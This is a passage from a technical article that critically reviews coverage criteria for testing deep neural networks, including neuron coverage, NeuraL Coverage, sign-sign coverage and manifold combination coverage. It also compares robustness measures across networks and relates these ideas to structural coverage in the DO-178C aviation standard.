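Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that neurons are the right thing to count. Visualisation research has found some neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars. If a picture of a cat activates such a neuron, the neuron counts as covered, even though the network's response to cars remains untested.

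### Coverage-guided tools against other ways of testing

Yan and colleagues found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than a gradient-based one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated and extended their experiments and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective.

A gradient attack is a hard baseline to beat, because it calculates which changes will push the network towards a mistake. Coverage-guided testing does worse than this baseline, so coverage is not the best guide to adversarial examples. It might still help a tester who can't use the network's gradients, or who wants to find other kinds of failure. To test this, researchers would have to compare a coverage-guided tool with a copy that makes the same changes to images but ignores coverage.

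Ming Yan (a different Yan), Junjie Chen and colleagues reported more favourable results in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), including some positive conclusions about the usefulness of coverage. They set out to include a more varied range of networks and three measures of test effectiveness, and found that structural and non-structural metrics complement each other. This evidence could reasonably lead a developer to use coverage alongside other measures, but it doesn't justify relying on one structural percentage.

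Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared testing with and without coverage on a task closer to real use, detecting people in crowded scenes. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person it finds, and CrowdHuman, a set of photographs of crowds. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it makes false detections.

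They altered photographs with natural changes, such as blurring or lower contrast, or with an attack that floods the image with false detections. An altered photograph counted as a bug if

(mAP on the altered image) / (mAP on the original) ≤ α

with α set to 0.6 or 0.3. In the versions guided by coverage, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. They used neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and the last two together. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector, which gave 16 detectors with a coverage requirement and four without one.

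| Bugs used for retraining | Coverage required? | Gain on clean images | Gain on adversarial images | Gain on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | yes | 26.3% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
| Natural changes | no | 25.9% | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial changes | yes | 26.4% | 63.5% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial changes | no | 27.2% | 67.2% | 36.4% |

The gains are relative to the original detector's performance. Retraining improved every detector, and requiring higher coverage did not significantly increase the gains. The slightly better results without this requirement are not good evidence that it does harm, because a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Each row without the requirement is based on only two detectors, and for natural changes their gains on adversarial images were 58% and 69%.

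The experiment also does not test whether searching for uncovered neurons would lead the tool to failures it would otherwise miss. The tool applies the coverage requirement to failures it has already found, so the requirement can only reduce their number. The experiment tests whether failures that raise coverage make better training material, and finds that they don't.

Before any retraining, Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured the original detector's neuron coverage on clean, adversarial and corrupted versions of the test images. The corruptions, which imitate natural disturbances, reduced the detector's precision from 43% to 25%. The corrupted images had slightly lower neuron coverage than the clean ones at all three thresholds, for example 63.7% against 64.8% with a threshold of 0.25. A tester who used neuron coverage to choose between the clean and corrupted sets would therefore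 have picked the clean images, on which the detector worked much better. The adversarial images had higher coverage, at 69.3%, which supports the suspicion that coverage responds to the particular way attacks disturb a network and not to failure in general.

### A criterion designed to answer the criticism

One response to these findings is that researchers have been using poor criteria. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues analysed the older criteria, set out eight requirements that a better one should meet, and proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC) to meet them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe the requirements in detail. A criterion should

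1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, instead of cutting it into on and off or into sections;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. analyse how the outputs in each layer are distributed;
4. consider density, because some combinations of outputs are common and others are rare;
5. make use of what the training data reveal about the network;
6. work as a matrix calculation, which graphics processors can do quickly;
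7. update efficiently as new tests arrive;
8. have no settings for the tester to choose.

The second requirement addresses the objection that neurons work together. The eighth would remove the arbitrary threshold that reversed the sign of some of the correlations Harel-Canada and colleagues found.

NLC starts from variance, which measures how widely a neuron's outputs spread around their average over the test suite. For each pair of neurons it uses covariance, which is positive if their outputs rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. For a layer l with m neurons,

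NLC_l = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

where cᵢⱼ is the covariance of neurons i and j, or the variance of neuron i when i = j. The score for the whole network is the sum over all its layers.

On the two tests from earlier, A1 in the toy network's first hidden layer outputs 0.4 and then 0, A2 outputs 0 and then 2, and A3 outputs 0 both times. The variances are 0.04, 1 and 0. The covariance of A1 and A2 is −0.2, which counts twice, once for each order of the pair. The absolute values add up to 1.44, and dividing by 9 gives 0.16. The same calculation for the second layer gives 10.67, so NLC is 10.83.

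According to Kim and colleagues, experiments by Yuan and colleagues showed that NLC outperformed other criteria, both in measuring a test suite's quality and in guiding the generation of new inputs. Kim and colleagues accept that the input-generation experiment was properly designed, so NLC's advantage in that task still holds. They dispute whether NLC is a coverage criterion and whether the experiments on suite quality were fair. Two members of Kim's five-person team had earlier helped develop surprise adequacy, a rival approach, but readers can check most of the team's objections with simple arithmetic.

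### Adding tests and losing coverage

Adding tests to a suite shouldn't reduce its coverage, because the new tests can't undo what the old ones exercised, but the formula for NLC allows this. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, though the larger suite has exercised more of the neuron's behaviour.

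Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and made their program keep a new test only if it raises the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the program keeps them with a score of 25, then adds 10 and −10 and ends with a score of 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the program rejects 5 and −5 because they would lower it.

Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice with three networks on each of two datasets. They shuffled the same test images 20 times and recalculated NLC after each shuffle. Each network's lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below its highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below on ImageNet. A 5% difference between two suites on ImageNet could therefore be due entirely to the order of the images.

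NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be given as a percentage, and developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage for networks isn't comparable with coverage for ordinary software and that developers should just aim for higher values. Aiming higher may be adequate for an automatic search, but anyone making a safety argument needs some way to judge whether a particular value is high enough. Kim and colleagues trace the difficulty to two of the eight requirements. Without sections or thresholds, the criterion has no list of conditions to meet, so coverage can't be calculated as the percentage met.

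Summing the layers also means that a tester could leave the earlier layers almost untouched and hardly reduce the score. In every network that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. In the toy network, the second layer contributes 98.5%.

This dominance can result merely from the scale of a layer's outputs. If we multiply the weights into the toy network's first hidden layer by 10 and divide the weights into the second by 10, every input still produces the same values in the second layer, so the network's output doesn't change. But the first layer's outputs become 10 times as large and their covariances 100 times as large, which raises that layer's score from 0.16 to 16 and the network's from 10.83 to 26.67.

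Kim and colleagues also object that adding up the absolute values of the covariances discards their structure. They compare two layers of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neighbouring neurons have a covariance of 1 and the outer two have a covariance of 0. In the second, the outer two have a covariance of 2 and the middle one has a covariance of 0 with each of them. The absolute values add up to 16 for both layers, so NLC is the same.

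They propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. It would give 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They present it as a promising direction and acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems. However, the determinant is zero if any neuron gives the same output on every test, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. Both conditions hold for the toy network's first layer, so it would score zero.

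### What makes one test suite better than another

To show that NLC measures quality, Yuan and colleagues needed pairs of test suites in which one was known to be better. They reasoned that a more varied suite should score higher. They compared three suites: 10,000 ordinary test images, 10,000 versions of 100 images with random noise added, and 100,000 versions made the same way. They expected the ordinary images to score highest and the 10,000 noisy versions to score lowest.

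Kim and colleagues reply that variety depends on the measure. Two images that look alike to a person may produce very different activity in a network. To show that a noisy suite needn't be less varied, they compared how often each level of neuron activity occurred in noisy suites and in the full CIFAR-10 test set. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. The divergence averaged 0.00006 for suites made from 100 randomly chosen images and 0.011 for suites made from 100 similar images.

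This makes the expected order less certain but doesn't overturn it. A low divergence means that the two suites produce activity with a similar overall distribution, and a small sample can match the distribution of a large set without containing its rare cases. Kim and colleagues also grouped the test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images could represent all the clusters, but this was guaranteed because they chose one image from each.

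The other comparison tested whether the criteria respond to failures. Yuan and colleagues expected suites of successful adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images, and with many of the older criteria they did. They then built a control suite from 1,000 images, altered in the same way as adversarial examples but without changing the network's answers. They expected this suite to score lower than the 10,000 ordinary images because it was smaller and contained no new mistakes. Only NLC scored it lower. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria were responding to unusual inputs rather than failures.

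Kim and colleagues argue that a test suite's coverage is different from its ability to reveal failures. A suite of unusual cases might find many failures but have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary behaviour untested. Altered images that don't change the network's answer can also be useful, since they lie nearer to the boundary between labels, where a later version of the network might make mistakes.

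Kim and colleagues support this with *mutation testing*, in which a tester deliberately introduces faults and checks whether the tests detect them. They used DeepCrime, which imitates common developer mistakes, to produce 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are clearly worse. Kim and colleagues describe altering "the original test set" without mentioning the 1,000-image limit that Yuan and colleagues used, so the experiment may not reproduce the original comparison exactly.

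The distinction between coverage and revealing failures is sound, but it creates a problem for the proposal by Sun and colleagues. Someone defending the proposal can still use coverage to describe how widely a test suite ranges over a network's behaviour. But to argue from coverage that the adversarial rate is low, they need separate evidence that suites with higher coverage reveal more failures.

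### Testing a criterion when nobody knows the faults

Researchers can't check directly whether a test suite has found most of a network's faults, because nobody has a complete list of them. They also disagree about what counts as a fault. Kim and colleagues note that coverage studies have concentrated on adversarial examples, while developers also count coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings. A coverage criterion that works well for one kind of fault may not work for the others.

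Kim and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that a stronger coverage criterion finds more faults, and that experiments have not yet shown this conclusively, even for ordinary software.

They suggest building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests of the one before plus some new ones. A larger suite can't be worse at finding faults, so researchers know the correct order and can measure how strongly each criterion responds. However, any criterion that never falls as tests are added will put the suites in the right order, even one that merely counts the tests. A useful criterion should rise more when the new tests are different in kind from the old ones than when they are near-copies, so researchers need to try both, adding the same number of tests each time.

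Deliberately introduced faults avoid this difficulty. Suppose a researcher trains 100 faulty versions of a network and draws 200 random suites of 500 images each. For each suite, the researcher measures coverage on the original network and counts how many faulty versions the suite exposes. Because all the suites are the same size, a clear positive correlation between the two would mean that coverage helps predict fault finding even when the number of tests is fixed. The main limitation is that the faults are artificial. Kim and colleagues would prefer a comprehensive collection of real faults from developers' work, but none exists.

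Another approach is to guide a test generator with the criterion and count the useful failures it finds. This measures what many testers want from coverage, and NLC did well in this kind of experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results show why the count should leave out unnatural images and repeated versions of the same mistake. The experiment also needs a comparison run that ignores coverage.

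These checks can also be applied to criteria that don't measure activity inside the network. Input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced in 2023, uses a separate network to summarise each input as a few numbers that describe its main features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that input distribution coverage correlates strongly with fault detection and complements neuron-based criteria by capturing the variety of the inputs.

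Sign-sign coverage still needs this kind of trial. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only neuron coverage, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested neuron coverage and two of the DeepGauge criteria. Their results give good reason to distrust those criteria as guides to failures, but don't show whether sign-sign coverage would do better.

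## Comparing two networks

Sun and colleagues wanted their tests to help developers compare networks, and they tried this on two networks that recognise MNIST digits. They chose a pair in which one network was "apparently better than the other", then checked whether coverage-guided testing would favour that network.

### A complex network and a simple one

Both networks are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters, here 5 by 5 pixels, across the image. Each filter produces one feature map. The complex network has 20 filters in its first convolutional layer and 40 in its second, while the simple one has 2 and 4. Both then have a fully connected layer of 128 neurons. In total, the complex network has 14,208 hidden neurons and the simple one has 1,536.

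Sun and colleagues tested sign-sign coverage between two pairs of feature maps in each network:

| Network | First-layer map | Second-layer map | Coverage (M) | Adversarial rate (AE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 1 | 1 | 99.7% | 1.6% |
| Complex | 1 | 2 | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 100.0% | 7.6% |
| Simple | 1 | 2 | 100.0% | 6.8% |

They concluded that the complex structure is justified because the simple network is much more susceptible to adversarial examples. This conclusion depends entirely on the adversarial rate, since coverage was slightly higher for the simple network.

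The gap in adversarial rates is probably too large to be due to chance. Coverage of 99.7% is possible only if the list contains at least 286 neuron pairs, and the maps are the same size in both networks. With one test per pair, the rates of 1.6% and 7.6% would therefore mean at least 5 failures in one network and at least 22 in the other.

These figures may not describe the whole networks. The tests covered two pairs of feature maps in each network, out of 20 × 40 = 800 in the complex one and 2 × 4 = 8 in the simple one. Training starts from random weights, so map 1 in one network has no particular relation to map 1 in the other. A claim about complex structures in general would also need several trained copies of each design, because two copies of the same design can differ in robustness.

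To cross-check the results of the coverage-guided tests, Sun and colleagues applied the FGSM attack to the MNIST validation images at four strengths, from 0.01 to 0.2. The two sets of results agreed.

The value of this agreement as evidence depends on which method generated those tests, and the paper does not specify that for this experiment. It used linear programming for its fully connected MNIST networks and the gradient search for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so the gradient search seems more likely here. But that search starts from the output of FGSM. If it was used, the cross-check was not independent, because anything that makes FGSM fail on a network could make both results look better than they should. Linear programming would have made the check more convincing.

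FGSM produced the same ranking without any coverage calculation. Testing a method on a pair where one network is obviously better is a reasonable first check, since a method that ranked them wrongly would be of little use. However, a random guess would be right half the time, and developers mostly need help when the better network isn't obvious.

### Ten networks and four criteria

The ten fully connected MNIST networks in the same paper are a harder test, because all have an accuracy of at least 97% and none is obviously the best. The table gives each network's sign-sign coverage, then its adversarial rate (AE) under each of the four criteria, as percentages. Coverage under the other three criteria was between 93.9% and 100%.

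| Network | Hidden layers | Sign-sign coverage | AE, sign-sign | AE, value-sign | AE, sign-value | AE, value-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 3 | 99.7 | 18.9 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 21.1 |
| N2 | 4 | 98.5 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| N3 | 4 | 99.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| N4 | 5 | 98.4 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| N5 | 5 | 89.1 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| N6 | 3 | 100 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
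| N7 | 5 | 86.9 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| N8 | 4 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| N9 | 3 | 100 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| N10 | 5 | 86.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

N1 has the highest adversarial rate under all four criteria, so a developer using any of them could reasonably suspect it of being fragile. N10 has the lowest rate under three of the four. The order of the other networks depends heavily on the criterion. For example, N9 has the second-highest rate under sign-sign coverage (12.0%) but the second-lowest under value-value coverage (6.7%). Its coverage is 100% in both cases, so coverage can't explain the difference.

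Ten networks form 45 pairs. Sign-sign and sign-value coverage rank 34 of these pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders, and the rest are ties. Sign-sign and value-value coverage rank only 26 pairs in the same order and 17 in opposite orders. Without N1 and N10, they rank nine pairs in the same order and 17 in opposite orders. For the remaining eight networks, the two rankings are therefore closer to opposite than to identical.

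Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because the value-value suites appear to be small. Sun and colleagues left the first neuron's change unspecified for this criterion, so one test for each second neuron is enough. N9 has 105 such neurons, counting the ten in the output layer, and 7 failures out of 105 gives its rate of 6.7%. The value-value rates of the other nine networks also match a whole number of failures divided by the number of second neurons, so Sun and colleagues very likely ran one test per second neuron. Three more failures would have moved N9 from the second-lowest rate to the fifth-lowest. Even if the tests were independent, a 95% confidence interval for N9 would run from about 3% to 13%, which includes the rates of nine of the ten networks.

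Coverage is no better at ranking the networks, because it depends on their depth. The four networks with five hidden layers have the four lowest sign-sign coverages. Sun and colleagues also observed that neuron pairs can become harder to cover deeper in a network. This may be partly because the linear programming generator keeps the on-off pattern of every earlier layer fixed, so it has more constraints to satisfy in deeper layers.

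### When the two figures point in opposite directions

If high M and low AE indicate robustness, one network is better than another only if it is at least as good on both figures and better on one. This rule gives only a *partial order*, meaning that some pairs of networks can't be ranked. Under sign-sign coverage, N3 has an M of 99.4% and an AE of 7.1%, while N10 has an M of 86.7% and an AE of 5.8%. N10 failed a smaller share of its tests, but those tests exercised less of the network. The rule ranks only 16 of the 45 pairs under sign-sign coverage, and N10 can't be ranked against any of the other nine networks. Even the complex and simple networks can't be ranked against each other, because the simple one has slightly higher coverage.

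One way to fill the gaps is to ask how much the missing coverage could matter. Suppose each covered neuron pair has one test pair. The lowest possible adversarial rate over all the neuron pairs is then M × AE, which assumes that none of the uncovered ones would have produced an adversarial example. The highest possible rate assumes that they all would have:

M × AE + (1 − M)

For N10 this is 0.867 × 5.8% + 13.3%, or about 18.3%.

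| Network | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| N10 | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Complex | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Simple | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The ranges for the complex and simple networks, using the first pair of feature maps in each, are far apart, so the 0.3% of neuron pairs that the tests missed in the complex network couldn't have changed the ranking. The ranges for N3 and N10 overlap, so the figures don't show which has the lower rate. The value-value rates correspond to whole numbers of failures only if Sun and colleagues divided by all the neurons, including the few they failed to cover. If they calculated the sign-sign rates the same way, N10's highest possible rate would be 19.1%, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

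N10 would have a higher rate than N3 if more than about a fifth of its uncovered neuron pairs had an adversarial example, compared with the 5.8% found for covered pairs. It is hard to say how likely this is. Uncovered pairs may need larger changes to the image, which are more likely to change the label.

On the other hand, some of the uncovered neuron pairs may be unreachable. If a neuron has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights from a ReLU layer, its sum is always negative. It can never switch on, so no test can cover a neuron pair that requires it to. Unreachable neuron pairs can't lead to adversarial examples, so they shouldn't be on the list. If all of N10's uncovered neuron pairs were unreachable, its true coverage would be 100% and its rate would stay at 5.8%, which would make it better than N3. To find out, a tester would have to prove which neuron pairs are unreachable,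 and failing to cover a pair doesn't prove that it is.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both networks have to start from the same images and classify them correctly before any changes. Otherwise a network that recognises only the easy images would be tested only on those and might look more robust. The developer should report accuracy separately for the same reason. If someone raised N1's output bias for the label "3" until the network gave that answer for every image, the hidden neurons would behave exactly as before, so their coverage on any given set of tests would not change. In tests that start from images of a 3, the adversarial rate would fall to 0%, so the altered network would score better than the original despite being useless.

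The norm and the distance bound must also match, because changing either can change the adversarial rate of the same network. The ten-network table doesn't state a bound, so its rates may combine barely visible changes to the input with much larger ones. A better table would report the share of all tests that are adversarial within each of several distances. If one network does better at 0.05 and the other at 0.2, the developer has to decide which size of change matters for the intended use.

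A fair comparison needs both the same generator and the same number of attempts on each network. Equal computing time would favour small networks with fast solver calls. Even within N10, a call took almost twice as long for the deepest neuron pairs as for the first ones, so an hour would allow about half as many attempts on the deepest pairs. Results from equal numbers of attempts are easier to interpret, provided the tester reports how many failed.

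Comparable denominators are harder to arrange. N1 has 2,860 neuron pairs between its hidden layers and N10 has 22,852, so one percentage point of coverage is about 29 pairs in N1 and 229 in N10. A wide layer also contributes more neuron pairs, and therefore more tests, than a narrow one. A tester could avoid some of this by calculating the adversarial rate per image, as the share of starting images for which at least one test fails. But this works only if every image gets the same number of tests on both networks, because otherwise the network with more neuron pairs would have more chances to fail on each image.

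The difference between the two networks' rates also needs error bars. Hundreds of tests may start from the same few images, so treating the tests as independent makes a comparison look more certain than it is. The developer can instead recalculate both rates many times on randomly drawn sets of starting images and see how often the ranking changes. This measures uncertainty about two particular trained networks. To choose between two designs, the developer also needs to train each one several times.

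Finally, an attack that works differently from the generator should give the same ranking. FGSM is a poor choice for checking a search that starts from FGSM. PGD is stronger but repeats the same kind of step as FGSM, so it may share some of its weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner's attack would be better, as would a mathematical proof if the networks are small enough. If the independent method reverses the ranking, the coverage-guided result shouldn't decide which network to use.

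### Coverage of the inputs

Defining coverage by the inputs rather than the neurons removes the problem of unequal denominators. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, proposes a criterion of this kind. To illustrate the problem, it compares two equally good networks, one built mainly from sigmoid neurons and the other from tanh neurons. A sigmoid neuron's output is always above 0, so with a threshold of 0 a single input gives nearly 100% neuron coverage. A tanh neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so coverage is much lower. The same tests would therefore appear thorough on the sigmoid network and inadequate on the tanh network.

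Their criterion, *Manifold Combination Coverage* (MCC), relies on the idea that realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images. Most random arrangements of pixels don't look like a handwritten digit, and a few numbers can describe the ones that do. The method has four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a separate pair of networks. The encoder compresses each image into d numbers, and the decoder turns d numbers back into an image.
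2. Divide the range of each number into k sections, each containing an equal share of the training images.
3. Encode every test image and record which combination of sections it falls into.
4. Calculate coverage as (combinations that the tests reach) / kᵈ.

In an MNIST example, d is 2 and k is 10, so there are 100 combinations. A suite of 45 images covered 34 of them. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out images of 2 and 6, and when they decoded some of the uncovered combinations, the decoder produced images of those digits. These images showed what the suite was missing more clearly than a list of uncovered neurons would.

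The denominator, kᵈ, is the same for every network that performs the task, so two networks tested on the same suite always have the same coverage. MCC can't rank them because it depends only on the tests, and the comparison has to come from how many of those tests each network gets wrong. M and AE are less clearly separated, since both depend on the network and the tests together.

A fixed denominator can still be awkwardly large. Byun and colleagues' experiments used d = 7 with k = 5 or 6, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. A suite of 10,000 tests can reach at most 12.8% of the first or 3.6% of the second. Some combinations may also correspond to no realistic image, just as some neuron pairs may be unreachable.

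They compared MCC with criteria based on neurons using nine networks: three designs, each trained on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on dashboard images for predicting steering angles. From a large pool of test images, they built suites by adding images in random order and keeping only those that raised coverage. They limited the size of the suites so that no criterion could win just by keeping more tests. These are the shares of tests that revealed a failure when chosen at random and with the two MCC settings:

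| Task | Random choice | MCC, k = 5 | MCC, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | 11–12% | 7–8% | 7–8% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet and ResNet | 11% | 11–12% | 12% |
| Steering, three networks | 16–17% | 31–50% | 40–65% |

MCC found more failures than random choice only in the steering task, where the test images came from quite different circumstances from the training images. Choosing the images on which a network was least certain worked better than any coverage criterion, raising the share of failures to 41% on the MNIST version of LeNet. But this method can't provide a neutral test suite for comparing networks, because each network is uncertain about different images.

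MCC suites scored higher than random suites on what Byun and colleagues call semantic balance, a score of up to 1 for how closely the labels in a suite match their distribution in the training data. For steering, MCC suites scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and random suites about 0.64. A balanced suite is useful for comparing networks, since one made up mostly of straight roads would favour a network that is good at driving straight.

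However, different encoders divide up the images differently, so coverage figures are comparable only if the same encoder produced them. The encoder also learns from training images and may be unable to represent a kind of input that is missing from them, such as the snow-covered signs in the earlier example.

MCC is better suited to testing whether a network handles new, realistic inputs than to testing adversarial robustness. Byun and colleagues compare these two purposes to functional testing and penetration testing (a simulated attack on a computer system), and argue that each needs its own tests. An adversarial image looks almost the same as the original, so the encoder should usually place both in the same combination, and adding the adversarial image would then not raise coverage.

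### Measuring robustness directly

A developer who only wants to know which network is more robust doesn't need to measure coverage. Some researchers call the largest change that a network tolerates on a single image its *critical epsilon*, but it is difficult to combine the values for many images into one score. A common choice is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size ε. But the ranking of two networks can reverse when the developer picks a different ε.

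In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose fixing the share of images instead. The user picks a tolerable share of exceptions, σ, for example 5%. The robustness margin is then the largest change that all but 5% of correctly classified images can withstand, which is the 5% quantile of the critical epsilons. If the margin is 0.03 for one network and 0.05 for another, the second withstands larger changes for the same share of images.

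They also calculate a confidence interval for the margin. The simpler of their two methods sorts the critical epsilons from smallest to largest and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as limits. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest value to the eleventh-smallest. This method fails on small samples because the sample may not include any of the weakest images. Among 20 randomly chosen images, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none belongs to the weakest 5%, and then even the smallest value overestimates the margin. The other method assumes that the logarithms of the critical epsilons follow a normal distribution, which lets it use the whole sample rather than two values from it.

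Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three MNIST networks, using a verification program to find each critical epsilon to within 0.002. The simpler method needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the other needed about 100. With fewer images the intervals usually overlapped, so the result was more likely to be a tie than the wrong network. The researchers recommend adding images until the intervals separate. This saves computation, but repeated checking makes it more likely that the intervals will separate by chance, so the conclusion is less certain than a 95% interval suggests.

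The results also show that direct measurement still requires judgement. In the earlier study that supplied the three networks, one had the largest average critical epsilon and another had the largest minimum. At σ = 5% the two were equally robust. Which network is preferable may depend on whether the developer cares about typical images or the weakest ones. Three small networks are also too few to show how well the methods work elsewhere, and verification is too slow for many larger networks. The margin excludes images that the network already misclassifies, so accuracy has to be considered separately.

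Distance to the nearest adversarial example is not the only thing that matters. In Downing and Bultan (2023), *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, the proposed measure is the proportion of the region around an input where the network keeps its answer:

R = (inputs in the region that receive the same label) / (all inputs in the region)

The one-input network from earlier should answer "no" for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 but is wrong above 0.55. It is wrong on a quarter of the region, so its R is 75%. A second network that is wrong only between 0.55 and 0.56 would have an R of 95%. In both networks, the nearest wrong answer is 0.05 away from the starting point of 0.50. Ordinary verification checks only whether a network is wrong anywhere in the region, so it would fail both and give the developer no reason to prefer the second.

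The measure is harder to calculate for realistic networks. Symbolic methods turn the network into a set of constraints and calculate how much of the region satisfies them. They can prove that a region contains no wrong answers, but Downing and Bultan note that they are difficult to scale. Sampling works on very large networks because it only requires running many inputs from the region. If the network answers 3,000 random inputs correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most about 0.1% of the region, but can't conclude that it is never wrong there. That difference may hardly matter for random noise, but it matters for an attacker, who needs only one input that the network gets wrong and won't look for it at random. Downing and Bultan suggest combining sampling with symbolic methods, but their paper is an argument for further research and contains no experiment comparing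 networks.

For cameras and medical equipment, the relevant changes are often blur, noise or poor lighting. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues) measures robustness to one such change at a time. The tester chooses a plausible range for the change and a minimum acceptable accuracy. Robustness is the share of that range where accuracy is at least the minimum. If blur runs from 0 to 1 and accuracy is acceptable only from 0 to 0.7, robustness to blur is 70%.

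With the minimum acceptable accuracy set at 80%, the MNIST network scored 100% for random noise, 66% for zoom and 0.1% for blur. A single robustness score would hide that almost any blur in the chosen range lowers the network's accuracy below that minimum. A comparison therefore needs a separate score for each alteration the networks are likely to encounter.

Testing every level is slow. The reference calculation for zoom used 1,024 levels and took almost 30 hours. Arcaini and colleagues developed a method that concentrates on levels where accuracy may cross the minimum. For zoom, it used 40 levels, took 42 minutes and gave 68%, compared with 66% for the reference. Evenly spaced levels did just as well for zoom. For blur, however, 16 evenly spaced levels gave 6.25%, while the new method gave 0% and the reference gave 0.1%.

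The method also reports a maximum error, which holds if accuracy doesn't curve more sharply between tested levels than the tester assumed. If two networks score 66% and 69%, each with a possible error of two points, the developer can't yet say which is more robust. The score also doesn't reflect how far accuracy is above the minimum. With a minimum of 80%, a network with 81% accuracy at every level and one with 99% both score 100%.

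## What safety standards use coverage for

Coverage already has an official role in aircraft and car safety, which is part of its appeal for neural networks. Sun and colleagues point out that several demanding safety standards include structural coverage, meaning coverage of a program's internal parts. But those standards use coverage for a narrower purpose than measuring robustness or comparing programs.

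### Coverage in aviation software

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. It assigns each program a level based on the worst effect that a failure could have, and the level determines which kinds of structural coverage the developer needs:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | statement and decision |
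| C | major | statement |
| D | minor | none |
| E | no effect on safety | none |

Developers derive the tests from the software's requirements. They then check whether every requirement has adequate tests and whether those tests exercised all the code. The second check is called structural coverage analysis. If the tests missed some of the code, the developers have to find out why.

The decision from the earlier MC/DC example, ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), shows how this works. Suppose it controls an alarm, and the requirement is that the alarm sounds when a is above 3, unless c is 4. A tester who has read only the requirement might write three tests. With a = 5, b = 2 and c = 5, the alarm should sound. It should stay silent if a drops to 1 or if c changes to 4. The program passes all three tests, and both statement and decision coverage are 100%. But (b = 0) was false every time, so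 the tests don't achieve MC/DC. There are four possible explanations:

- *A test is missing.* Another requirement mentions b, but its tests are incomplete. The tester adds one.
- *A requirement is missing.* The engineers always meant the alarm to sound when b is 0, but nobody wrote it down. They add the requirement and then test it.
- *The code is unintended.* The condition is left over from an earlier version, so the programmer removes it.
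- *The code is deactivated.* The condition is for a different model of aircraft. The developer shows that it can't be switched on by accident in this one.

Adding a test with b = 0 just to raise the percentage would defeat the purpose. Without a requirement, the tester doesn't know whether the alarm should sound, and a test that uses the program's own output as the expected result would always pass.

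Structural coverage therefore helps developers find gaps but doesn't measure the quality of the software. Every Level A program must reach full coverage or have an explanation for whatever its tests missed, so coverage can't show which of two approved programs is safer. It also can't show that the requirements are right. If the alarm should have sounded whenever a was above 2, a program that followed the faulty requirement could still pass all its tests with 100% MC/DC.

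### What carries over to a trained network

A single image can run nearly all of a neural network's code, so developers have to apply this reasoning to neurons and neuron pairs instead, but the four explanations are hard to apply to these.

In the toy network, neither (0.1, 0) nor (0, −1) switches on neuron A3, so its neuron pairs are uncovered. The tester can easily find an input that switches on A3, such as (0, 1). But no requirement mentions A3, so the tester can't tell whether the original tests should have included an input like this or whether the network will ever receive one.

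A missing requirement is just as hard to identify. A programmer who finds (b = 0) can ask colleagues what b is for, but nobody chose A3's formula, −x₁ + x₂, for a reason they could now explain. A neuron in a real network may combine hundreds of values this way.

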